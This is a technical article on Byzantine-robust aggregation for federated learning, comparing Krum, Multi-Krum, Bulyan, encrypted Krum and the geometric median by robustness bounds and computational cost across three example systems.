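# Scaling Byzantine-Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning: Krum, the Geometric Median and Sketching

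## What a robust aggregator must do and how its cost is counted

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participating device or machine (a client) computes a change to the model from its own data, and a central server combines the changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the name with mobile phones in mind, because their photos and typed messages make good training data but are too private to collect. The server has no access to the data, so it cannot check that a client computed its change correctly, and a faulty or hostile client can send anything. Researchers call such a client Byzantine, after the Byzantine generals problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. A robust aggregator combines the changes in a way that keeps the result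 close to what the honest clients alone would have produced.

### One round, and what one client can do to it

At the start of a round, the server picks n clients at random and sends them the current model, a list of d parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, a vector of d numbers that is either a gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) or the change in the parameters. The server combines the n updates into one, applies it to the model and starts the next round. The original algorithm averages the updates, weighting each by the number of training examples the client holds. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the problems of a deployed system but did not study them.

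The n updates form the rows of an n × d matrix G, as in *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018). A Byzantine client controls one full row of G, which is enough to corrupt an average of the rows.

Suppose four honest clients training a two-parameter model send (1, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 1), whose mean is (1.5, 1.5). A fifth client can make the average of all five vectors exactly (−10, 0) by multiplying that target by five, subtracting the honest sum (6, 6), and sending the result, (−56, −6). *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the server uses any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. Weighting clients by dataset size therefore gives no protection.

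A vector like (−56, −6) is easy to spot by its length, but a much shorter one can also do harm. Sending (−6, −6) brings the average to zero, which stops training. Attackers who collude can send even shorter vectors. If 10 of 50 clients collude, each needs to send only −4 times the honest mean to cancel the other 40. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) likewise note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that moderate values are hard to detect and can still reduce accuracy considerably.

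### The threat model

Analyses usually assume that at most f of the n clients are Byzantine, with f below n/2. The server is trustworthy and knows f, or a safe estimate of it, but not which clients are Byzantine. The Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see the honest updates before sending their own, and can coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues (2017) assume attackers have all these abilities, as does *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025). In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) withhold from the attacker only the random numbers that the server draws while aggregating, which matters for any rule that uses randomness.

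Few real attackers could see every honest update in time to react to it. The assumption that they can is deliberately pessimistic, so that a guarantee proved under it also covers weaker attackers and accidents such as software bugs or stalled machines. However, f counts clients, so the guarantee holds only if the damage stays within f rows of G. Xie and colleagues also consider faults anywhere in the matrix, such as bits that flip on the way to the server. A few such flips per column can corrupt every row, and then no rule that returns one of the n updates unchanged is safe.

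Honest clients' updates differ systematically when their datasets come from different distributions, in which case the data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). For example, one person's phone holds that person's photos and phrases, which are not a representative sample of everyone's. An honest client with unusual data can therefore look much like an attacker to the server.

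### The robustness requirement

Yin and colleagues point out that a server which ignores its clients and always outputs zero is perfectly immune to Byzantine failures, and useless. The requirement therefore has to concern closeness to the honest mean. The version that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced runs as follows. Take any set S of n − f updates. Let m be their mean and let s be their spread, meaning the average squared distance from m to the updates in S. An aggregator with output F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible G and every such set S,

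‖F − m‖² ≤ κ · s

The inequality has to hold for every S because the server cannot identify which n − f clients are honest. A smaller constant κ means a better rule.

In the five-client example, each honest update is at squared distance 0.5 from the honest mean, (1.5, 1.5), so the spread s is 0.5. The output of a rule with κ = 1 would have to be within about 0.71 of that mean. The attacked average was (−10, 0), at a squared distance of 134.5 from the mean, or 269 times s. The attacker could have moved the average arbitrarily far away, so no finite κ holds for plain averaging.

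The bound depends on how much the honest clients disagree, rather than being a fixed error, and Allouah and colleagues show why with an example of zeros and ones. Suppose five clients send the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and f = 1. If the client that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest updates agree perfectly, their spread is zero, and the rule must output exactly 0. If a client that sent 0 is Byzantine instead, the honest mean is 1/4, so the output of 0 is wrong by 1/4. The server cannot tell these cases apart from the five numbers. In the second case the squared error is 1/16 and the honest spread is 3/16, so κ cannot be below 1/3. For general n and f, the same argument gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). It also shows why f must stay below n/2. If two clients send 0, two send 1 and f = 2, either pair could be the honest one, and the rule would have to output both 0 and 1.

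So the error an attacker can hide is proportional to the disagreement already present. Part of that disagreement is sampling noise, which arises because each client computes its update from a limited batch of examples. Larger batches reduce this noise. The rest comes from non-IID data, and averaging does not remove it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that some error therefore remains however long training runs.

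Byzantine clients limit accuracy even when the data are IID. Yin and colleagues find that if every client holds N examples from one common distribution, no method can push the error in the learned parameters below the order of (f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN), at least for strongly convex problems, the best-behaved kind. The 1/√(nN) term is the ordinary sampling error of a dataset of nN examples, and the Byzantine clients cause the other term. More data per client shrinks both terms, but recruiting more clients while the Byzantine share f/n stays the same shrinks only the sampling error.

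Values of κ from different papers are not always directly comparable. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) removes the squares from the definition, so its constant must be squared before it is compared with one from Allouah and colleagues. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) writes its robustness coefficient as ν. Lee and colleagues measure the error against the variance of the honest updates in their most variable direction. On that scale, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can be off by a factor of order √d, although each has a κ that does not depend on d. These results are consistent because the spread s adds up the variance in all d directions, so it can be as much as d times the variance in the most variable one.

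### Three example systems

The resources a rule needs depend heavily on whether n or d is large. The three systems below differ in this respect. System A has a model about the size of a standard image classifier, System B has a language model and few clients, and System C has a small model and many clients. Every number takes 4 bytes.

| System | n | f | d | One update | Update matrix G | d by d covariance matrix | Lower limit on κ |
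|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 25 million | 100 MB | 5 GB | 2.5 PB | 0.33 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 345 million | 1.38 GB | 88 GB | 476 PB | 0.50 |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 10 million | 40 MB | 40 GB | 0.4 PB | 0.125 |

The covariance matrix records how each parameter of the update varies with every other parameter across clients. Textbook methods for finding suspicious directions begin by computing it. In system B it would take 4 × (345 million)² bytes, about 476 petabytes, or more than five million times the space of G. Because the matrix is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but that is still 238 petabytes. Even C, with the smallest model, would need 400 terabytes. Lee and colleagues rule out methods that scale as d² for models above 2³⁰ (about a billion) parameters, but the matrix is already impractically large for all three examples, which are smaller than that.

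### Four costs under one O(·)

A paper on robust aggregation typically gives a single complexity, such as O(nd), which describes how the work grows with n and d but ignores constant factors. This usually covers only the server's arithmetic. Running the aggregator also takes server memory and network traffic, and it reduces accuracy in all the rounds when nobody attacks.

**Server arithmetic.** O(nd) means the server reads through the updates a fixed number of times, doing a little work on each number in G. Plain averaging takes O(nd), as does one pass of the usual algorithm for the geometric median. O(n²d) means the server compares every pair of updates across all d numbers, as in Krum, which scores each update by its distances to its neighbours. O(d²) means the server does something for every pair of parameters. In system A, nd, n²d and d² are 1.25 billion, 62.5 billion and 625 trillion.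 In system C, which has a thousand clients, they are 10 billion, 10 trillion and 100 trillion, so n²d is a tenth of d². Filling in the covariance matrix takes O(nd²), because each of its d² entries is a sum over n clients.

The near-linear baselines treat each of the d coordinates separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the n values, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest and averages the rest. Allouah and colleagues list the computational complexity as O(nd) for the median and O(nd log n) for the trimmed mean. In the five-client example, where one of the updates is (−56, −6), the median returns (1, 1) and the trimmed mean returns about (1.33, 1.33), while the mean of the honest updates is (1.5, 1.5).

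**Server memory.** To compute a plain average, the server can add each update to a running total as it arrives and then delete it, which takes 100 MB in System A. To compute a median, the server needs all the values at once, so it has to keep G, which is 5 GB. Both rules take O(nd) arithmetic, but the median needs fifty times as much storage. The server can process G a block of columns at a time and leave the rest on disk, but it has to store the whole matrix until the round ends.

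**Network traffic.** Each client uploads d numbers regardless of how the server aggregates them. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less. At 1 MB/s, one update takes 40 seconds to upload in system C, 100 seconds in A and 23 minutes in B. The upload takes less time only if the client compresses its update before sending it, so a faster aggregator does not help.

In measurements on real systems, communication tends to take more time than robust aggregation. *Garfield* (2020) describes a system for Byzantine-resilient training. When nobody attacked, communication made up more than 75% of the extra time that resilience added, and robust aggregation less than 11%. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) reports about 24 seconds of communication and 4.6 seconds of robust aggregation for the language model ALBERT-large on 16 machines, even though their links ran at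 1 GiB/s, roughly a thousand times faster than the phone uploads above. These figures are weak evidence about a system like C, because 16 is a small n and the arithmetic of a pairwise rule grows with n², while the time for one client to upload its update does not grow with n.

**Accuracy when nobody attacks.** Robust rules ignore or discount some of what clients send, so they lose good information when every client is honest. A trimmed mean set to f = 16 in system B discards 32 of the 64 values in every coordinate in every round, even without an attack. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) studied this effect in theory and experiment. An aggregator set to a larger f withstands more Byzantine clients, but it can perform worse when there are fewer than expected, or none. The loss can be modest. Lee and colleagues report that their own aggregator,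 RandEigen, lowers model accuracy by at most 2% when there is no attack. That figure covers only RandEigen on their benchmark tasks, but an operator can measure the loss in another system by training it twice without an attacker, once with the robust rule and once with the plain average.

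## Running Krum and paying for its pairwise distances

Krum outputs one of the n updates unchanged, namely the one whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it. Blanchard and colleagues introduced the rule and named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server runs it in three steps:

1. Compute the squared Euclidean distance between every two updates.
2. For each update, add up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. This sum is the update's score.
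3. Output the update with the lowest score. If several tie, take the client with the lowest identifier.

In the five-client example with f = 1, each score is a sum of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 distances.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the others, nearest first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1; 1; 2; 3313 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 1; 1; 2; 3428 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1; 1; 2; 3298 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 1; 1; 2; 3413 | 2 |
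| 5 (Byzantine) | (−56, −6) | 3298; 3313; 3413; 3428 | 6611 |

The four honest clients tie for the lowest score, so Krum outputs the first client's update, (1, 2). Its squared distance from the honest mean is 0.5, compared with 134.5 for the attacked average. The shorter vector (−6, −6), which brought the average to zero, would also be rejected, with a score of 211.

Krum can select a Byzantine update, but only one close to the honest ones. If the fifth client sends (1.1, 1.1), Krum selects that update, with a score of 0.84. This does no harm here, because (1.1, 1.1) is nearer to the honest mean than any honest update.

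Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat a rule that scores each update by its sum of squared distances to all the others. The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to them. If the fifth client sends (−56, −6) as before and a sixth sends (−10, 0), the mean of the other five, the sixth client has the lowest score and the server applies the attackers' vector. Krum avoids this because the honest clients' scores leave out the remote vector.

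The number n − f − 2 comes from the proof. Each update is compared with n − 1 others, so its score leaves out f + 1 of them, at most f of which are Byzantine. An honest client's score therefore leaves out at least one honest update that lies farther away than every neighbour in the score, so a Byzantine neighbour cannot add more to the score than that honest update would have.

Up to f of the n − f − 2 neighbours may be Byzantine. At least one must be honest, or the winning update could be far from every honest one, so Krum requires n > 2f + 2. Systems A, B and C need at least 23, 35 and 203 clients, and all three have enough. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a weaker requirement would suffice.

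Software will not necessarily catch it when Krum runs with too few clients for its guarantee to hold. With n = 4 and f = 1, Krum still compares each client with one neighbour and returns an answer, although the guarantee needs five clients. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which tests Krum with four clients, warns against confusing the condition for computing Krum with the condition for its resilience.

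### The variance condition

Having enough clients is not sufficient for the proof. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution (which rules out non-IID data) whose mean is the true gradient g. Let V be the variance, meaning the expected squared distance of an honest update from g. They prove that Krum's expected output points in roughly the direction of g if

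η² · V < ‖g‖², where η² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

For system A, η² is 2 · [40 + (380 + 3,900)/28], or about 386. The gradient's squared norm must exceed 386 times the variance, so its norm must exceed about 20 standard deviations. The threshold is 31 standard deviations for B and 157 for C.

Larger batches help, because averaging over b examples divides V by b. But the gradient shrinks during training and the sampling noise does not shrink with it, so the condition eventually fails. If the gradient's norm falls tenfold, clients need batches a hundred times larger to keep the same ratio of gradient to noise. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η standard deviations. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

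*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls this the variance-to-norm condition. The paper proves that no aggregation rule can satisfy it when honest clients add Gaussian noise to their updates to protect individual training examples, because that noise remains when the gradient vanishes. It also notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

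The constant is very loose. If the honest clients in the five-client example draw their updates at random from the four vectors in the table, then V is 0.5 and ‖g‖² is 4.5. Their ratio is 9, which is below η² = 18, so the condition fails even though Krum gave a good answer. Even with f = 0, the formula gives η² = 2n, or 100 for 50 clients, because the proof adds up the possible error of every client that might win, although only one does.

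The (f, κ) requirement gives a better estimate, since it does not involve the length of the gradient. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* analyses a version of Krum that scores each update over n − f vectors, counting the update itself. The winner's score is then at most 2(n − f)s, where s is the spread of the honest updates around their mean m. At least n − 2f of the vectors in that score are honest. For each such vector x, the output F satisfies ‖F − m‖² ≤ 2‖F − x‖² + 2‖x − m‖². Adding this up over the honest vectors gives

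(n − 2f) · ‖F − m‖² ≤ 4(n − f)s + 2(n − f)s

so κ is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). That is 8 for system A, 9 for B and 6.75 for C. In A, the output lies within √8, or about 2.8, standard deviations of the honest mean. If the honest mean is longer than that, the output cannot point away from it.

A simple attack shows how much of this margin colluders can use. Suppose all ten Byzantine clients in A send the same vector, at distance δ from the honest mean. Each of their scores sums 38 squared distances. Nine are zero, and the other 29, to honest updates, are about V + δ² each. If the honest noise is spread over many parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2V, so an honest client scores about 76V. Krum selects the colluders' vector if 29(V + δ²) is less than 76V, which requires δ to be below about 1.27 standard deviations. Once the gradient is shorter than that, they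 can send a vector that points slightly backwards and Krum will select it. On these estimates, Krum's breaking point in system A is between 1.3 and 2.8 standard deviations. This is far below 20, but a gradient that shrinks towards zero will eventually fall below it.

### One matrix product instead of a loop over pairs

To compute one squared distance, the server subtracts, squares and adds d times. Each of the n updates has n − 1 distances to the others, so computing them all takes O(n²d) time. Sorting every client's distances adds O(n² log n), for the total of O(n²(d + log n)) that Blanchard and colleagues state. Sorting contributes little to this total. In system C, it takes around 10 million comparisons, while n²d is 10 trillion.

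The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, so half of the work is redundant. That leaves 1,225 pairs in A and 499,500 in C. At three operations per coordinate, the totals are 92 billion and 15 trillion operations, about 74 and 1,500 times as many as a plain average needs. Only using fewer clients or shorter approximations of the updates would reduce the count substantially.

The server can do this work much faster than the operation count suggests, because

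‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩

and every term on the right is an entry of the Gram matrix GGᵀ. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the updates and its other entries hold their inner products. In the five-client example, the first two updates have squared lengths 5 and 8 and inner product 6, so their squared distance is 5 + 8 − 12 = 1, as in the table. One matrix product therefore gives all the distances, after a few additions per pair.

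The matrix product takes about as many operations as a loop over pairs, but it moves far less data, which matters because processors do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from main memory. For each distance, the loop reads two whole updates (200 MB in system A), which are too large to stay in the processor's cache, and it uses each number it fetches in a single subtraction. A good matrix-product routine loads a block of columns of G narrow enough to fit in the cache, and computes that block's contribution to all the inner products before loading the next block. At best it reads G once, while the loop reads each update n − 1 times.

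The times below assume a server that reads 100 GB per second from memory and performs a trillion operations per second.

| System | Pairs | Gram matrix | Data read by the loop | Data read by the product | Loop | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,225 | 10 KB | 245 GB | 5 GB | 2.5 s | 0.13 s |
| B | 2,016 | 16 KB | 5.6 TB | 88 GB | 56 s | 2.8 s |
| C | 499,500 | 4 MB | 40 TB | 40 GB | 400 s | 20 s |

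Memory speed limits the loop and arithmetic speed limits the product, which comes out about 20 times faster in all three systems. In system A, both methods take much less time than the 100 seconds a client needs to upload its update at 1 MB/s. In system C, where the upload takes 40 seconds, the loop would take up most of the round, but the product would not.

These times are estimates, and the papers on two public libraries contain no measurements to confirm them. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) includes Multi-Krum but evaluates aggregators by accuracy under attack. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) compares six aggregators by accuracy, and Krum is not one of them. An operator can measure the ratio by running both methods on a random matrix of the right shape.

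The contributions of different column blocks add up, so several machines can each take a share of the columns and send back one n × n matrix, which is only 4 MB even in system C. Once the server has identified the winner, it needs only that row of G.

Computing distances from the Gram matrix loses some precision. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven digits. If clients send whole models instead of changes, the squared lengths may be a million times the squared distances, so the subtraction that gives the distances leaves about one correct digit. The server can fix this by first subtracting the current model from every row, which doesn't change the distances. Subtracting the mean of the rows would be a poor choice because a single Byzantine client can make the mean enormous. The server should also reject updates that contain infinite values or whose squared lengths would overflow,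 since these produce undefined entries in the matrix.

### Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum discards n − 1 updates in every round, so its output has about the same variance, V, as a single client's update, while the average of 50 honest updates has variance V/50. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) reports experiments with 20 workers and no attackers in which Krum was among the slowest rules to converge on handwritten digits, although the gaps were tiny. Multi-Krum, which averages m selected updates, did as well as plain averaging.

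Blanchard and colleagues define Multi-Krum (they write m-Krum) as running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until m updates have been selected. Their proof requires n − m > 2f + 2, which allows m up to 27 in system A, 29 in B and 797 in C. They say Multi-Krum takes m times as much computation as Krum. But removing an update does not change the distances between the others, so a server that stores the distances does the n²d computation only once.

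A simpler version computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) defines Multi-Krum this way. Blanchard and colleagues also suggested this version but did not prove its resilience. In the five-client example with m = 4, it returns (1.5, 1.5), exactly the honest mean. The repeated version could not safely make a second selection there, because only four clients would remain. Both versions are called Multi-Krum, so an operator should check which one a library implements.

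In high dimensions, both versions can miss a large change to a single coordinate, because Euclidean distance pools all d coordinates. Suppose the honest updates in system A vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 25 million coordinates. The squared distance between two of them is then about 50 million. An attacker can take the honest mean and shift one coordinate by 5,000 standard deviations. The squared distance from this vector to an honest update is also about 50 million, half from the honest client's noise and half from the shift (5,000²).

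El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan in 2018 to close this gap. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select θ updates. Then, in each coordinate, it finds the median of the θ selected values and averages the θ − 2f values closest to that median. This average excludes the value that is 5,000 too large, because enough honest values lie closer to the median.

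*FedGraM* gives θ = n − 2f, while Guerraoui and colleagues give θ = n − 2f − 2 and require n ≥ 4f + 3. The smaller value fits Krum, whose guarantee holds only with at least 2f + 3 updates, because exactly that many remain for the last selection. With θ = n − 2f, only 2f + 1 would remain.

System A needs 43 clients to run Bulyan and has 50. It would select 28 updates and average 8 values in each coordinate. System C needs 403 clients and has 1,000. System B needs 67 and has 64, so it can run Bulyan only if its operator lowers f from 16 to 15. Bulyan's variance condition is no easier to meet than Krum's, because Guerraoui and colleagues give both the same constant.

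If the server running Bulyan stores the pairwise distances, it does the n²d distance computation once, then makes a pass over the selected updates that takes about as much computation as a coordinate-wise median. If it recomputes the distances for every selection, the distance computation grows about 16-fold in A and 330-fold in C.

### Distances between encrypted updates

Updates can reveal private training data, so some systems keep them encrypted or split them among several servers. No server can then read each update, which makes the Gram matrix much harder to obtain.

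*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) runs Krum on encrypted updates with two or more servers. With two servers, each client sends one encrypted half of its update to each. The encryption is homomorphic, so the servers can add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. For every pair of clients, the servers subtract one update from the other, square the difference in each coordinate and jointly decrypt the result. All the updates are multiplied beforehand by a random factor r that no single server knows, so the decrypted values are r² times the true squared differences. This hides the updates but preserves the order of the distances, so the servers can compute the scores and pick the winner without further encryption.

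The traffic with two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters was as follows.

| Clients | Pairs | Krum | Krum, per pair | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.11 GB | 2.4 MB | 0.06 GB |
| 50 | 1,225 | 3.22 GB | 2.6 MB | 0.82 GB |
| 100 | 4,950 | 13.03 GB | 2.6 MB | 2.26 GB |
| 200 | 19,900 | 26.18 GB | 1.3 MB | 5.92 GB |

Up to 100 clients, Krum's traffic is nearly proportional to the number of client pairs. At the same rate, 200 clients would need about 52 GB, twice the figure reported in the last row. That figure is hard to reconcile with the quadratic growth that Kasyap and colleagues themselves describe, so planning for 52 GB is safer.

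Encrypted Krum took more than 100 seconds of server time with 100 clients, on a machine with 112 logical processors. Computing the same Gram matrix without encryption would take about 2 milliseconds on the server assumed above. Each client spends only about 0.18 seconds, and adding servers shortens the computation. Another server must also check each server's work, which takes one modular exponentiation and one pairing (a slower cryptographic operation) per coordinate.

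The servers decrypt a value for every coordinate of every pair, so the traffic should grow roughly in proportion to d as well. System A has as many pairs as the 50-client test and 250 times as many parameters, so it would need about 800 GB per round. System C would need around 130 TB. Encrypted Krum is therefore practical for a few dozen clients training a small model, but not for any of the three example systems.

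## Computing the geometric median in a few passes

Krum takes on the order of n²d operations because it compares every pair of updates. The geometric median needs only the distances from the n updates to a single point, which the server moves a few times until it settles. It is the point z with the smallest sum of distances to the updates x₁ to xₙ:

‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, which gives distant updates far more influence than they have on the geometric median. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The geometric median usually differs from all n updates, and the server can compute it without knowing f.

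*Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to Pierre de Fermat, who posed it for three points in the early 1600s. Evangelista Torricelli solved that case with ruler and compass. Even for five points, no general formula in terms of roots exists, so in practice everyone approximates the median.

### Why a minority of clients cannot drag it away

If z moves directly away from an update, the distance between them grows at the same rate however far apart they are, so each update pulls on z with unit force. If z were far from the honest updates, all n − f of them would pull it back in nearly the same direction, while the Byzantine updates could pull the other way with a force of at most f. As long as f is below n/2, the honest updates' combined pull is stronger and moves z back toward them.

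The triangle inequality turns this into a bound. Let m be the mean of any n − f updates, s their spread, and D the distance from m to the geometric median. The sum of distances at the median is no larger than at m. Moving from m to the median shortens the distance to each of the other f updates by at most D, and an update x in the chosen set is at least D − ‖x − m‖ away from the median. Adding these up gives

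(n − 2f) · D ≤ 2 · (sum of ‖x − m‖ over the chosen n − f updates)

The average of ‖x − m‖ is at most √s, so κ is at most 4 · ((n − f)/(n − 2f))².

An attack shows how much of that margin colluders can use. Suppose, as in the earlier attack on Krum, that the honest noise is spread over many parameters, so every honest update lies about √V from the mean in its own direction. The f colluders all send vectors far away in one direction. The median then settles at the distance D where the pull of the honest updates, (n − f) · D/√(V + D²), equals the colluders' pull, f.

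| System | Bound on κ, geometric median | Bound on κ, Krum | Shift under attack, geometric median | Shift under attack, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 8 | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| C | 5.1 | 6.75 | 0.11 | 1.12 |

The shifts are in standard deviations (√V) of an honest update. The two rules have similar worst-case bounds, but in system A these attackers can move the geometric median only a fifth as far as they can move Krum. They can reverse the direction of the geometric median's output only when the gradient is shorter than about 0.26 standard deviations.

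Xie and colleagues prove a variance condition for the geometric median that is similar to Krum's. The gradient must exceed (2(n − f)/(n − 2f)) · √(n − f) standard deviations. This threshold is 17 in A, 21 in B and 68 in C, compared with 20, 31 and 157 for Krum. This condition is also very loose.

When nobody attacks, the geometric median loses little compared with averaging. With IID data and many parameters, all the updates are about equally far from the centre, so they get nearly equal weights and the result is close to the mean. In the 20-worker tests by Xie and colleagues, the geometric median converged just like plain averaging, and still did so when six workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in each coordinate. Krum was among the worst under that attack, but the gaps between the robust rules were tiny, and random vectors are a weak attack.

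### Weiszfeld's algorithm

At the geometric median the pulls cancel, so the unit vectors pointing from z to the updates add up to zero. Solving that equation for z gives

z = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ − z‖

The weights depend on z, so z can't be computed directly from this expression. Weiszfeld's algorithm, published in 1937, starts from a guess, computes the weights from it, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats.

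The sum of distances cannot increase from one pass to the next. For any η > 0, the distance ‖z − x‖ is at most ½(‖z − x‖²/η + η), with equality when η = ‖z − x‖. If the server sets each η to the current distance, these bounds add up to a quadratic that equals the sum of distances at the current guess and is never below it elsewhere. The weighted average minimizes that quadratic, so the sum of distances there is no higher than at the current guess.

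In the five-client example, the honest updates are (1, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the Byzantine client sends (−56, −6). The distances from the plain mean, (−10, 0), to these updates are 11.2, 12.2, 11.0, 12.0 and 46.4. Weighting each update by the reciprocal of its distance (0.089, 0.082, 0.091, 0.083 and 0.022) gives an average of (−1.90, 1.06). The distances from this point are 3.0, 4.0, 2.9, 3.9 and 54.6, and the second weighted average is (0.55, 1.38).

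| Passes | Estimate | Byzantine client's share of the weight | Squared distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−10, 0) | 20% | 134.5 |
| 1 | (−1.90, 1.06) | 5.9% | 11.8 |
| 2 | (0.55, 1.38) | 1.5% | 0.92 |
| 3 | (1.07, 1.42) | 0.4% | 0.19 |
| Limit | (1.19, 1.44) | 0.3% | 0.10 |

Krum's output for the same five updates was at squared distance 0.5.

The original algorithm fails if a guess lands exactly on an update, because computing the weight then requires dividing by zero. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a smoothed version, in which wᵢ = 1/max(ν, ‖xᵢ − z‖) for a small constant ν. This is equivalent to requiring η ≥ ν in the argument above. Smoothing raises the average distance by at most ν/2 above the true minimum, and if the geometric median is at least ν away from every update, the smoothed version has the same minimum.

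They prove that the error in the average distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t passes, apart from that ν/2. In their experiments it shrank much faster, and three to five passes gave a good solution. The many-parameter picture used for the attack above may explain why. If the guess is at distance D from the honest mean and the colluders are far away, the next guess is at distance (f/(n − f)) · √(V + D²). In system A, a guess that starts 3 standard deviations from the honest mean is 0.79 away after one pass, 0.32 after two and 0.26 after three, which equals the limit to two decimal places.

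### Choosing the starting point and the smoothing constant

With only three passes, the result still depends on where the algorithm starts, and an attacker can exploit this. If the ten Byzantine clients in system A send vectors a million standard deviations long, they move the plain mean by 200,000 standard deviations. Each pass then divides the error by about four, and after three passes it is still about 3,900 standard deviations.

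Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, start from the current model, which corresponds to an update of zero. Long vectors cannot move that starting point. But a client that returns the model unchanged sends an update of exactly zero, which gets an enormous weight when ν is tiny. If the fifth client in the example does this and ν is 10⁻⁶ (the value Pillutla and colleagues use), three passes only reach about (0.00004, 0.00004), so training stalls. Each pass multiplies the distance from zero by almost four, so the algorithm would need around ten passes to get away from zero.

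A larger ν fixes this. With ν = 0.5, two passes from the same start give (1.05, 1.05). With many parameters, setting ν to, say, a tenth of the typical distance between the guess and the updates should reduce accuracy only slightly, because the honest updates are nearly always further than ν from the guess. A server that can read the updates can also start from their coordinate-wise median or run more passes.

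### The cost of a pass

In each pass, the server computes n distances and one weighted average. Computing all the distances uses each of the nd numbers once, and so does computing the average, so a pass takes about 2nd steps, where a step is one subtract-square-and-add or one multiply-and-add. Three passes take about 6nd steps. Krum's distances take n(n − 1)d/2 steps, which is about (n − 1)/12 times as many.

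The times below are for the server assumed earlier for Krum.

| System | Steps, three passes | Steps, Krum's distances | Time, three passes | Time, Krum's matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 billion | 31 billion | 0.2 s | 0.13 s |
| B | 132 billion | 696 billion | 3.5 s | 2.8 s |
| C | 60 billion | 5 trillion | 1.6 s | 20 s |

In A and B, Krum is slightly faster than the geometric median despite taking four or five times as many steps. Memory speed limits both the geometric median's passes and Krum's loop over pairs. The geometric median has a large advantage only when there are many clients, as in C.

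The times assume that the server reads G once at the start and once per pass. A simple program would read it twice per pass, first to compute the distances and then to compute the average. The server can avoid the second read by processing G in blocks of columns. It computes one block of the new estimate and, while that block of G is still in the cache, adds the block's contribution to the next set of distances.

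### Running the iterations on n weights

Every estimate after the first pass is a weighted average of the updates, so the server can describe it by n weights instead of d coordinates. Let K be the Gram matrix GGᵀ and let a be the list of weights, scaled to add up to 1. Then z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, and

‖xᵢ − z‖² = Kᵢᵢ − 2(Ka)ᵢ + aᵀKa

Once the server has K, it can compute all n distances from K and a without reading G. A pass then takes about n² multiplications, which is 2,500 in system A and a million in C. When the weights stop changing, the server reads G one last time to form the weighted average.

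On the assumed server, the Gram matrix product takes about as long as n/20 ordinary passes, which is 2.5 passes in A, 3.2 in B and 50 in C. In A and B, the server can therefore run hundreds of iterations in about the time of three or four ordinary passes, which removes the danger of stopping too early. In C, ordinary passes are much faster than the Gram matrix method. A server that already computes K for Krum can add the geometric median by reading G once more. The earlier precautions about precision also apply here.

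### A worst-case guarantee in nearly linear time

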